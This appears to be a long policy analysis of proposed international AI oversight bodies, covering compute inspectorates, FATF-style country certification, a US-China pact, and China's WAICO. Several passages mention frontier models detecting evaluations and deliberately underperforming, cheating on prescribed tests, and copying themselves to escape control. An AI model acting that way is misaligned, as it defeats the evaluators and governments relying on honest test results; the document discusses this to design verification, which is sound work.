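The 16-chip limit is based on how long that many chips would take to reach each threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a smaller cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but not the ban. Enforcing the limit would require an enormous search. Scher and colleagues think that large data centres are easy to find but that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. An inspectorate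 that had to find such clusters would probably need far more staff than the IAEA, whereas Belfield's could begin with a few dozen sites.

Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's board, but it looks more like a Security Council with two members, either of which could veto the technical body's decisions. Under their draft, the council approves inspections prompted by suspicion and acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The halt agreement partly makes up for the veto by letting the two countries verify each other's compliance independently.

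### Measuring material and judging ability

Many researchers doubt that the nuclear model suits AI at all. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that software spreads easily and changes fast, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the major governments already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI threatens national security, though neither the United States nor China signed the Call.

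Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a more basic objection, which has four premises:

1. The IAEA's findings are credible because inspectors measure physical things, such as centrifuges and isotopes.
2. Nobody can measure AI capability in this way. A test can show that a model has an ability, but cannot prove that it lacks one.
3. Inspectors can check nuclear material without being as capable as the people they inspect, but they can't judge a capability without matching it.
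4. Frontier models already perform at expert level on some tasks, and can often detect that someone is testing them.

Rost concludes that an IAEA for AI would copy the agency's form without the knowledge that supports its findings.

The IAEA does measure physical material, but its measurements can be off by several bombs' worth of plutonium at a large plant, and inspectors cannot measure material that a country hides. More importantly, the agency does not measure whether a country is capable of building a weapon. Japan has tonnes of plutonium and could presumably build one if it decided to, but inspectors confirm only that the material is still in peaceful use.

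Rost is right that tests cannot prove an ability absent. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. This is reasonable if the model performed as well as it could, but failure is much weaker evidence of safety if the model may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

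Inspectors can often measure an ability greater than their own, provided that they can check the results and the model makes a real effort. For example, anyone can see which of two computers won a game of chess. To test a model's help with biological weapons, Righetti suggests a controlled trial in which non-experts attempt the work, and the testers only need to judge how far each group got. Deception by the model is therefore a bigger problem than the inspectors' intelligence, and hiring cleverer inspectors might not solve it.

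### Checking inputs and procedures instead

An inspectorate could avoid much of this problem by not judging capability. In Gomes's version, it would confirm how much compute a developer used, the type and size of the model, whether the developer completed the required safety tests, and what limits it declared on the model's use. Chips would generate the routine records. Inspectors would investigate further if the records did not match the declared work, a report failed to arrive, a credible outsider reported a breach, or a run exceeded an agreed threshold. The response to a breach would escalate from required correction under closer monitoring to loss of certification. Serious cases would go to governments, which could cut off the developer's supply of chips. Gomes concedes that confirming this information at scale without exposing secrets is still a research problem.

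This approach can check much of what the biological-weapons rule requires, because inspectors can establish that the developer ran the required test, when, and on which model, without understanding the biology. The same is true of rules about securing model weights or reporting large training runs. However, the inspectors' findings would be only as reliable as the test the standard prescribes. If models learn to cheat on that test, inspectors would certify that it was properly run even though its result was wrong.

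The approach works much less well when governments want to limit an ability itself, for example by forbidding any model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict capability before training. Even if the compute needed for a given ability falls only threefold a year, as they assume, a run at their 10²² reporting threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ today in a little over four years.

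To slow this down, the halt agreement would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea but consider it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That might work, but research ideas are easy to share by email, and inspectors would have to supervise a branch of science, which is very different from counting chips. Checking inputs is a convincing basis for an inspectorate that enforces procedures, but it can only delay an ability that governments want to ban permanently.

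Published models are another gap, because an inspector at a data centre can do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. Hatz notes that these models have no real nuclear parallel.

### Iraq, North Korea and the veto

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and accounted for the declared material. Iraq was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had concentrated on verifying what Iraq declared and had little power to look for undeclared activities. They discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council gave them much wider access. An AI inspectorate that visited only declared data centres would likewise miss secret ones, a serious gap given that about a million advanced chips may be unaccounted for.

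In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The next year it refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze the programme for some years, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions over the country's nuclear weapons only after the test.

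Rost points out that any country can leave the NPT with 90 days' notice. That notice period would be far too short for AI. In 90 days, the data centre in the previous section's worked example could do about 300 times as much training as the halt agreement allows. A country could give notice, start a run of that size, and finish it before its obligations ended. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in known places partly so that other countries could disable them quickly. The threat of this might deter a small state, but threatening a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous.

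Rost also says that penalties can take decades, citing the Board's finding in June 2025 that Iran was in breach. This is a little unfair, because the Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, about four years after Iran's secret enrichment plant became public, though even that delay would be too long for AI.

The American and Chinese vetoes in the Security Council make this worse, but a more basic mismatch would remain without them. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the two countries that lead in AI, whereas the IAEA mostly checks countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT lets five countries keep theirs (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites that those five volunteer.

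The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for that job. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles and the 1991 START treaty, the two sides inspected each other. START alone led to hundreds of visits in its first few years, according to Scher and colleagues. Neither treaty depended on the Security Council, because each side could respond to cheating by leaving. The halt agreement, with its American and Chinese inspectors, resembles these treaties more than the IAEA.

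But both superpowers wanted those limits. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Hatz cites research arguing that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries getting the bomb. The Chinese government could easily see Belfield's chip agreement as another Baruch Plan, although it would offer China a way to regain access to chips that it can't buy now.

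### Trade secrets

Belfield recalls that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied successfully against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose its secrets. The convention still has no inspectors. Belfield would therefore limit visits to the largest data centres, where inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

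To protect its secrets, a country can reject individual IAEA inspectors and, under the Additional Protocol, cover sensitive equipment during a visit. AI inspections add the risk that an inspector might take the model itself by copying its weights. The halt agreement would forbid inspectors to remove storage devices or data, and would log their access. Its technical body could still demand copies of the model during training, and it would share information about declared runs with the United States and China.

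Under a halt, a company might accept these inspection rights, because the training runs would be small and use techniques that everyone already knew. If frontier development continued, the same rights would let Chinese officials read OpenAI's newest training code and American officials read DeepSeek's, and neither government would agree to that. An inspectorate working during continued development would need arrangements such as the trusted clusters and stored fingerprints described earlier.

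### Building the monitors before the treaty

If an AI treaty is years away, governments might still build part of the inspectorate in advance, as they did for the nuclear test ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its own in 2023. Without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, usually known as the CTBTO, to build the monitoring network.

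The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has finished about 300 of the 337 stations and laboratories planned for its monitoring network, which detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, the first when it was only partly built. It costs roughly $130 million a year. All signatories receive the data, and some also use it for tsunami warnings, which gives countries with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to host a station.

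The technical work began even earlier, in 1976, twenty years before there was a treaty to sign. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War started work in Geneva on the design of a shared seismic network. They later tested it by exchanging data between countries, so by the time governments negotiated seriously, they had a good idea of what the network could detect.

Some verification, but not all, can therefore come before a binding agreement. The CTBTO may not send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty takes effect. The CTBTO also had a settled rule to work from, because the treaty text bans every nuclear explosion, however small. No equivalent text exists for AI. Monitoring stations in other countries can detect the ground shaking from an explosion, but a training run produces no signal they could pick up. Satellites can find a large data centre, but their images can't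 show whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions.

An early AI body would thus depend much more on volunteers. It could run practice inspections at data centres whose owners agreed, test sensors and secure clusters on real workloads, and publish how often these methods missed a planted violation. This would replace guesses about the technology with evidence, as the Geneva group did for seismology, though it would not catch a government that wanted to cheat.

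The inspectorate could also start a register of chips without the United States or China. The signatories of the September 2026 Call include the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, and South Korea, which produces much of the high-speed memory for AI chips. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, but Scher and colleagues point out that it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI. The United States could still put heavy pressure on all three governments not to take part.

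## A standards board that rates countries

A standards board would write safety standards for frontier AI, judge whether each country enforces them and publish the verdicts. Other countries would then limit their AI trade with those that failed. The board would review governments, whereas an inspectorate would have to enter laboratories and data centres, possibly against their governments' wishes. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposed such a board in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He sees little hope at the moment of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, but thinks governments could build the board in a few months.

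*Country-level certification* means judging whether a state regulates its AI developers adequately, instead of inspecting the developers directly. Finance, aviation and shipping have used versions of it for decades.

### How the board would work

Governments would found the board with a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting, and the members would then agree on standards. Trager suggests banning the development of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and requiring states to make their companies accept monitoring and outside safety evaluations. Countries would also have to supervise any AI that develops its own successors with little human involvement, and be able to stop it. Each member would write the standards into national law and enforce them on its own companies.

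The board would certify the countries that meet the standards and name those that don't. Members would exchange AI technology only with certified countries. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains pass through a badly regulated country, and stop selling that country chips, cloud computing and the most capable models. The board would get its information from companies that supply compute and from developers that agreed to share it.

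Much of this comes from an earlier and more detailed plan. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, called the body the International AI Organization and sketched what a certified country might have to license:

- every frontier model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations
- every firm that uses more than a set amount of compute for training
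- every data centre with more than about 1,000 chips, which could not serve unlicensed firms and would have to report customers training frontier models

At 10²⁴ operations, the first licence would now cover far more than the frontier. The plan also leaves out military AI.

A small state could ask the organization to monitor its firms, and the state would then impose any penalties. Kenya, for example, could take part without building its own technical agency.

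The 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues includes a clever approach to enforcement. Punishing another country is expensive, so each government would rather leave it to the others. The plan suggests making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept selling chips to a state that fails certification would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would become the default. However, such a strict agreement is harder to launch, and if one or two big markets left, others could follow until it collapsed.

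Under the biological-weapons rule, the board's reviewers would ask whether American law requires the test before release. Trager points out that they could answer this by reading American laws and executive orders, without sending anyone to California. They would also need to know whether the regulator employs people who can tell a good test from a bad one, and whether it would really hold up a release, which those documents wouldn't show. Even if a country met all three conditions, one of its laboratories could still cheat, because the certificate covers only the regulator.

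### The Financial Action Task Force

The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, though no treaty obliges them to. Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* (2026) counts 37 countries and two regional organisations as members, presumably because it leaves out Russia, which the FATF suspended in 2023. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, reported that the FATF's Paris secretariat had only 65 people.

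The FATF has 40 recommendations. For example, banks must know who their customers are, and authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company. Countries review one another against these recommendations. According to Just Security, a government first submits an account of its laws and of what it has done about known risks. A team of five or six assessors, most of them from other member countries, then visits and meets people in and outside government. The assessors score the country on each recommendation and on 11 outcomes, such as how well the authorities use financial intelligence. The FATF's members discuss and adopt the assessors' report before it is published. In the current round, every country also gets a roadmap of reforms with a deadline (FATF, 2026).

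The FATF can put a country with serious gaps on one of two lists. The *grey list* is for countries that have agreed to an action plan. It had 22 countries in February, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina replaced Namibia and Algeria in June, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), and four more countries left in October, so the list now has 18. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the *black list*. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but for Myanmar it asks only for extra checks on transactions.

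Neither list has legal force of its own. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), American banks' duties come from American law, and a grey listing does not require extra checks on every customer from the country. Many banks do more than the law requires because a mistake can be very expensive. TD Bank paid about $3.1 billion in penalties after failing to promptly report more than $400 million in transactions linked to a laundering network. A bank that expects modest profits from a listed country may decide that the business isn't worth the risk. The FACT Coalition's *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation* therefore calls the big banks "unofficial market enforcers".

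Mauritius, for example, was placed on the grey list in February 2020. Payments then became harder, foreign investment fell, capital left, and the European Union and Britain put the country on their own high-risk lists, according to Just Security.

The FATF's history only partly supports Trager's timetable. The FATF issued its first recommendations within a year of its founding, and it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it didn't publish its first blacklist until 2000, eleven years after it was founded. An AI board could probably write standards in its first year, but its members might need much longer to agree on penalties.

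### Aviation and shipping

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. The audits cover eight elements of a country's oversight system. Five concern what the state has set up, such as its aviation law, and three concern what it does in practice, such as licensing and dealing with safety problems. If the auditors doubt that the state can properly supervise its industry, ICAO can declare a *significant safety concern*.

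ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but other governments can keep it out of their airspace. The underlying treaty obliges them to accept a foreign licence or certificate only if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards, so several governments run their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators, not individual airlines. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines can't add flights to the United States and may lose access altogether. After ICAO found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA downgraded Thailand the same year.

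ICAO also helps countries fix what its auditors find. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and France, Britain and Singapore donated courses, according to Trager and colleagues.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) also audits its member states, and these audits have been mandatory since 2016. Shipping has a second safeguard, because officials in any port can board a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe. They apply the rules even to ships from countries that never signed them. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country with lax enforcement, but officials can still inspect it wherever it docks.

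| | Finance (FATF) | Aviation (ICAO) | Shipping (IMO) | Proposed AI board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What reviewers rate | A country's laws and their results | A country's safety oversight | A country's application of shipping treaties | A country's regulation of developers |
| Who acts on a bad result | Banks and their regulators | Other countries' aviation authorities | Port officials | Governments that control imports and exports |
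| Usual penalty | Slower and costlier transactions | Limits on flights | Detention of ships | Loss of chips, cloud services, models or customers |
| Where outsiders can check | At the bank handling the payment | At the airport | At the port | When a model goes on sale, if the importing country tests it |

The last row shows a weakness of the AI version. An aircraft from an uncertified country is easy to recognise at the gate, but nobody can tell by looking at software whether a model from an uncertified country wrote part of it. The 2023 plan would keep out goods whose supply chains include such AI, though Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. Customs officers could hardly apply the rule to ordinary goods, but governments could apply it to direct sales of frontier models, which have few, well-known sellers.

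### Laws on paper and results

Countries do change their laws and institutions to get off the grey list. Côte d'Ivoire joined it in October 2024 and agreed to an action plan. By this October it had tightened bank supervision, made company ownership easier to trace and increased its money-laundering investigations and prosecutions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF assessors visited to check that the reforms were real before the country came off the list.

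It is much less clear whether all this reduces crime. The FATF has scored countries' effectiveness separately from their laws since 2013 (Brown, *Intelligence back into FIUs*, 2026), and its new president, Giles Thomson, says effectiveness has to improve. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that firms spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance, that recorded confiscations remain small and that nobody measures how much crime the system prevents. *Beyond Integrity* (2026), from the British security think tank RUSI, calls the present compliance regime ineffective. That may be too harsh, since nobody knows how much laundering there would be without the rules, but it is a poor sign that the question is still open after 37 years.

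An AI board would find effectiveness harder to score. Financial reviewers can count convictions, such as the 6,441 for money laundering that the United States obtained between 2021 and 2025, but AI regulators have hardly any cases. If no one has used a model to make a pathogen, that may be because of excellent regulation or luck. Reviewers could instead check the regulator's files on a sample of recent releases to see whether it received the test results in time, questioned weak results and ever delayed a model. This would require access to some confidential material, making the reviews more intrusive than Trager's example of reading the statutes suggests.

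They would also have to work faster. The FATF has evaluated the United States only three times since 1989, most recently this year. An AI board could review the few countries with frontier developers every year, and the rest when something changed, such as the opening of a very large data centre.

Poor countries do worst in the financial reviews. Thomson said in October that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries received the lowest rating for effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these governments lack the staff and money to comply, and a listing makes foreign finance more expensive. The FATF agreed the same month to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity, The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reported.

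An AI board could do more damage than this if its members traded only with certified countries. Under the FATF's system, a country trades normally until it fails a review, whereas a certificate system would exclude it until it passed one. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, could lose access to chips and cloud services while it waited for a review. The board could avoid this by exempting countries below a compute threshold and naming only those that host frontier development and supervise it badly.

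Governments can also abuse an international standard. The FATF's October 2001 recommendation on charities described the whole sector as particularly vulnerable to terrorist financing. According to Just Security, some governments used the recommendation to justify restricting groups they disliked, and the FATF dropped that description only in 2016. A rule requiring states to license AI developers could similarly help a government control models' answers about politics. The board would be wise to limit its standards to a few dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

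### If the United States or China fails

A board that could discipline every country except the United States and China would miss most of the danger. The FATF has just faced a similar problem in evaluating the United States. Its members adopted the evaluation in October, and the FATF published it on 1 December. The country scored high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and met 30 of the 40 recommendations fully or largely, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). The FATF put it under enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to fix the main problems. *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes the report on "longstanding gaps" in company transparency and in the rules for professions outside finance.

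One of those gaps had grown during the review. A 2021 law required American companies to tell the government who owns them. In August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted them and said it would delete the information that Americans had supplied (National Law Review, *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies*, 2026). At the time, Côte d'Ivoire was making company ownership easier to trace to get off the grey list.

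The contrast doesn't prove favouritism, though it looks bad, because a country with such high overall scores would not normally be listed. The evaluation shows that other governments can review the United States in detail and publish unwelcome findings, even under an administration that announced in January that it was withdrawing from 66 international organisations. It is little evidence of whether they would dare to list the country. Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, had doubted beforehand that the FATF was built for such a job.

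The FATF has listed a great power before. Russia was on the first blacklist in 2000, passed a law against money laundering, came off the list in 2002 and became a member the next year. But when it was listed, Russia was not yet a member and wanted to join. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members have suspended it but have not agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it. The FATF decides by consensus, which makes it hard to list a country with powerful allies, let alone one of the most powerful members.

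An AI board could choose another voting rule. Trager and colleagues mention weighting votes by economic size, but this would favour the United States and China. A majority vote that excluded the country under review would solve the problem in principle, but the United States and China would have less reason to join a board that could outvote them. If they stayed out, the other members could list them freely but would then have to decide how to act on the listing.

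According to Trager, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-printing machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory, and Japan and Taiwan their materials for making chips. A board without a treaty might find it easier to include Taiwan, which already takes part in the FATF's Asia-Pacific affiliate as Chinese Taipei.

These threats would work slowly against the United States or be very hard to carry out. The country has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, while China has 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An embargo would leave those chips running. A Dutch ban on selling machines to American factories would also do little as long as Taiwan kept making chips for American companies. Taiwan and South Korea could hurt American developers quickly, but both rely on the United States for their defence.

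Washington could also retaliate. ASML's machines contain American parts, and much of the world relies on American cloud services. The 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models in June, the subject of Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), cut off users in other countries even though they were not the target of a trade dispute. The suppliers seem unlikely to impose an embargo because the United States had failed to pass a testing law, though they might after a disaster.

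A listing would take little away from China, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship its most advanced machines there. As with Belfield's chip agreement, certification could instead be a reward, if it gave China a way to buy those products. But Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, because governments also restrict them for military reasons. China could therefore change its laws, pass the review and still get no chips, unless the United States and its allies promised in advance to relax some controls.

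Refusing imports is a more believable threat than an embargo. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets. An American developer that wanted those customers would have to comply even if Congress did nothing. The European Union already has the legal power to keep a model off its market.

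Aviation offers an encouraging example. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA, probably the most respected aviation regulator in the world, had certified the aircraft and at first let it keep flying after the second crash. China grounded it the next day, and the European Union and many others followed before the United States did. These governments acted without an ICAO finding against the United States, and they grounded one model of aircraft instead of punishing the whole country. Governments could treat a frontier AI model the same way. This would protect people who use the model in their countries, but it would not protect them from a system that escapes from an American laboratory before it goes on sale.

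Trager nevertheless thinks that the United States and China would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. China joined the FATF in 2007, and American companies might prefer one set of international standards to many national ones. The board would also be useful elsewhere, because developers are building data centres in many countries and some could move risky training to wherever the rules are weakest, much as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules. Listing has most reliably changed the behaviour of small and medium-sized states, so a board could make such havens much less attractive. But it would struggle to persuade the United Arab Emirates to enforce rules that the United States ignored.

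### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former chair of the FATF's risk group who also headed Israel's anti-laundering authority, agrees with Trager that finance is a better model than nuclear control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure rather than at recognisable state sites. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, Wagman (2026) proposes that independent panels judge both companies and states by results rather than by detailed technical rules, which would be out of date within months. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. The plan would need both an understanding between the United States and China and a broader coalition, such as the G20.

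Four months later, Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, addressed the obvious objection that neither country will hold back if it suspects the other is racing ahead in secret. They are also unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI. But neither would gain from AI that copies itself and escapes control, or that helps someone cause a biological catastrophe. Wagman would limit the pact to such dangers and have the two governments agree beforehand on warning signs. These might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than the safeguards, certain development work would slow or pause.

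Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Cheating only has to be likely enough to come to light, and expensive enough when it does, that complying is the better choice. As a rough formula, a government complies if:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If the other side would detect three violations in ten, the penalty has to be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter cheating. Better monitoring raises the detection rate and a coalition ready to restrict trade raises the penalty, and neither requires the governments to believe each other's promises.

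The argument is sound up to a point, and Cold War arms control worked in much the same way. Its weakness is that a government expecting the first superintelligent system to bring it lasting military dominance may think no trade penalty could outweigh that gain. The pact works better if both governments believe the winner of such a race might lose control of the system, because cheating would then endanger the cheater too.

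The warning signs also differ in how visible they are to outsiders, who have some chance of noticing a jump in the use of chips. They could learn how much research is done by AI inside a laboratory, or how the laboratory's models behave in tests, only from the developer, its staff or an evaluator working there. Wagman notes that having evaluators inside companies does not settle how Washington would know that Beijing is complying. A pact that relied mainly on these internal signs would need much more access than a standards board gets from reading laws, so the two governments might have to start with the signs they can check from outside.

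## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the proposal for a US-led body

China is founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the United States has not joined. WAICO has a treaty, 38 signatories and a headquarters in Shanghai, but no stated power to check what AI developers do. OpenAI has backed a US-led body that would include China, but this is still only an idea.

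### From a proposal to 38 signatories

The Chinese government proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* reported that Vladimir Putin supported the plan in talks with Xi Jinping in February 2026. But no country had formally announced membership before the signing, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026).

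Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance. 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists ten African countries, twelve Asian countries including China, four Latin American countries (Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela), and Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Sputnik's *多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). That brought the number of signatories to 37. In November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

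The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and every EU member were missing from the original group. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, attributes India's absence to Pakistan's presence and to India's interest in European regulation, and thinks Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice but to sign because they owe China so much. That explanation seems too simple for Kenya, which also signed the September 2026 Call and belongs to the network of national testing institutes. Kazakhstan and South Africa also signed both texts. These governments may simply want to join every organization that might write rules or distribute computing power.

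The 38 "founding members" are strictly speaking signatories, and each becomes a member only when it ratifies the agreement. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who has read its articles. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The Russian government accepted it later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

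Two countries are known to have ratified the agreement. Unless a third has too, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) does not yet exist in law. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the day the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so the first date may be a mistake.

### What the agreement lets WAICO do

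WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council has a quorum of two-thirds of the members and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26. If only 26 attended and all of them voted, 18 could carry a decision, so on paper the other members could outvote China.

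Because the organization can start with so few members, a handful of countries could make its first decisions. If only three countries had ratified, two could hold a valid meeting. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide a question, which is true if the other country abstains. Nobody is likely to take much notice of such decisions, but the founders might choose the first chair and write the financial rules before most signatories have joined.

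Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and a separate one for the poorest countries. WAICO may also earn money from joint projects and accept donations from companies, individuals and other governments. The Council must approve each donation, and none may distort the organisation's aims. This is a reasonable safeguard for a training programme, but WAICO would need a much stricter rule for donations from companies that make AI models if it ever judged those models.

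Article 3 of the agreement limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- run a platform that matches members' needs with what others can supply
- help countries build AI skills and infrastructure
- "align and coordinate" AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperate on science and encourage open-source AI
- promote global governance that converges with the UN's work
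- cooperate with other international organisations

The third function would let WAICO work on safety standards. Its Council could draft a test for the biological-weapons rule and ask members to adopt it. Magliveras imagines that the organisation might even produce legally binding principles. But the listed functions don't include imposing a standard on an unwilling member, testing models, inspecting laboratories, certifying anyone or punishing a breach. The Council may create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a testing committee without amending the treaty, but the committee would still need an invitation to examine a model.

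The founders do not seem to want much more than this. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes a platform for exchange that will place no "unnecessary" constraints on members' AI development. Its three priorities are, in order, capacity-building, practical cooperation between members, and support for the UN, and they do not include safety testing. Russian officials describing the same treaty start with technical standards and interoperability, perhaps because they also hope to sell Russian AI abroad.

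This order of priorities probably explains much of WAICO's appeal. Governments also put capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting, and China, WAICO's sponsor, has models to share. Xi promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly brings together things China already does with individual countries.

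Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 takes it more seriously. He argues in the same collection that an organisation that trains officials and convenes governments slowly shapes what they regard as good practice, and that China would use this to spread a model with strong state control over information. Both views could be right, because a ministry can easily come to learn how to regulate AI from a programme that began as aid, particularly if no one else offers training.

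In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a much stronger WAICO, a treaty body with binding safety standards and the means to monitor compliance. States would first sign a general convention and add obligations in later protocols, one of which could create a facility for evaluating frontier models. The signed WAICO agreement has the open membership Huang proposes, but not the obligations. Members could add them later, although they would then be asking China to accept inspections that the United States had not accepted.

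### The body that OpenAI backed

In May 2026, two months before the Shanghai signing, OpenAI supported the idea of a US-led global AI body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, described a formal framework for the leading governments. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. It would also give the United States and China a place to talk when relations were bad.

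The newspaper did not name anyone at OpenAI who had made the proposal, and it reported no reply from the White House. It gave no voting rules, budget or headquarters for the body, and did not say how the body would check compliance. As described, the body could write the test for the biological-weapons rule and warn members about a model that failed it, but it could not find out whether a laboratory had skipped the test.

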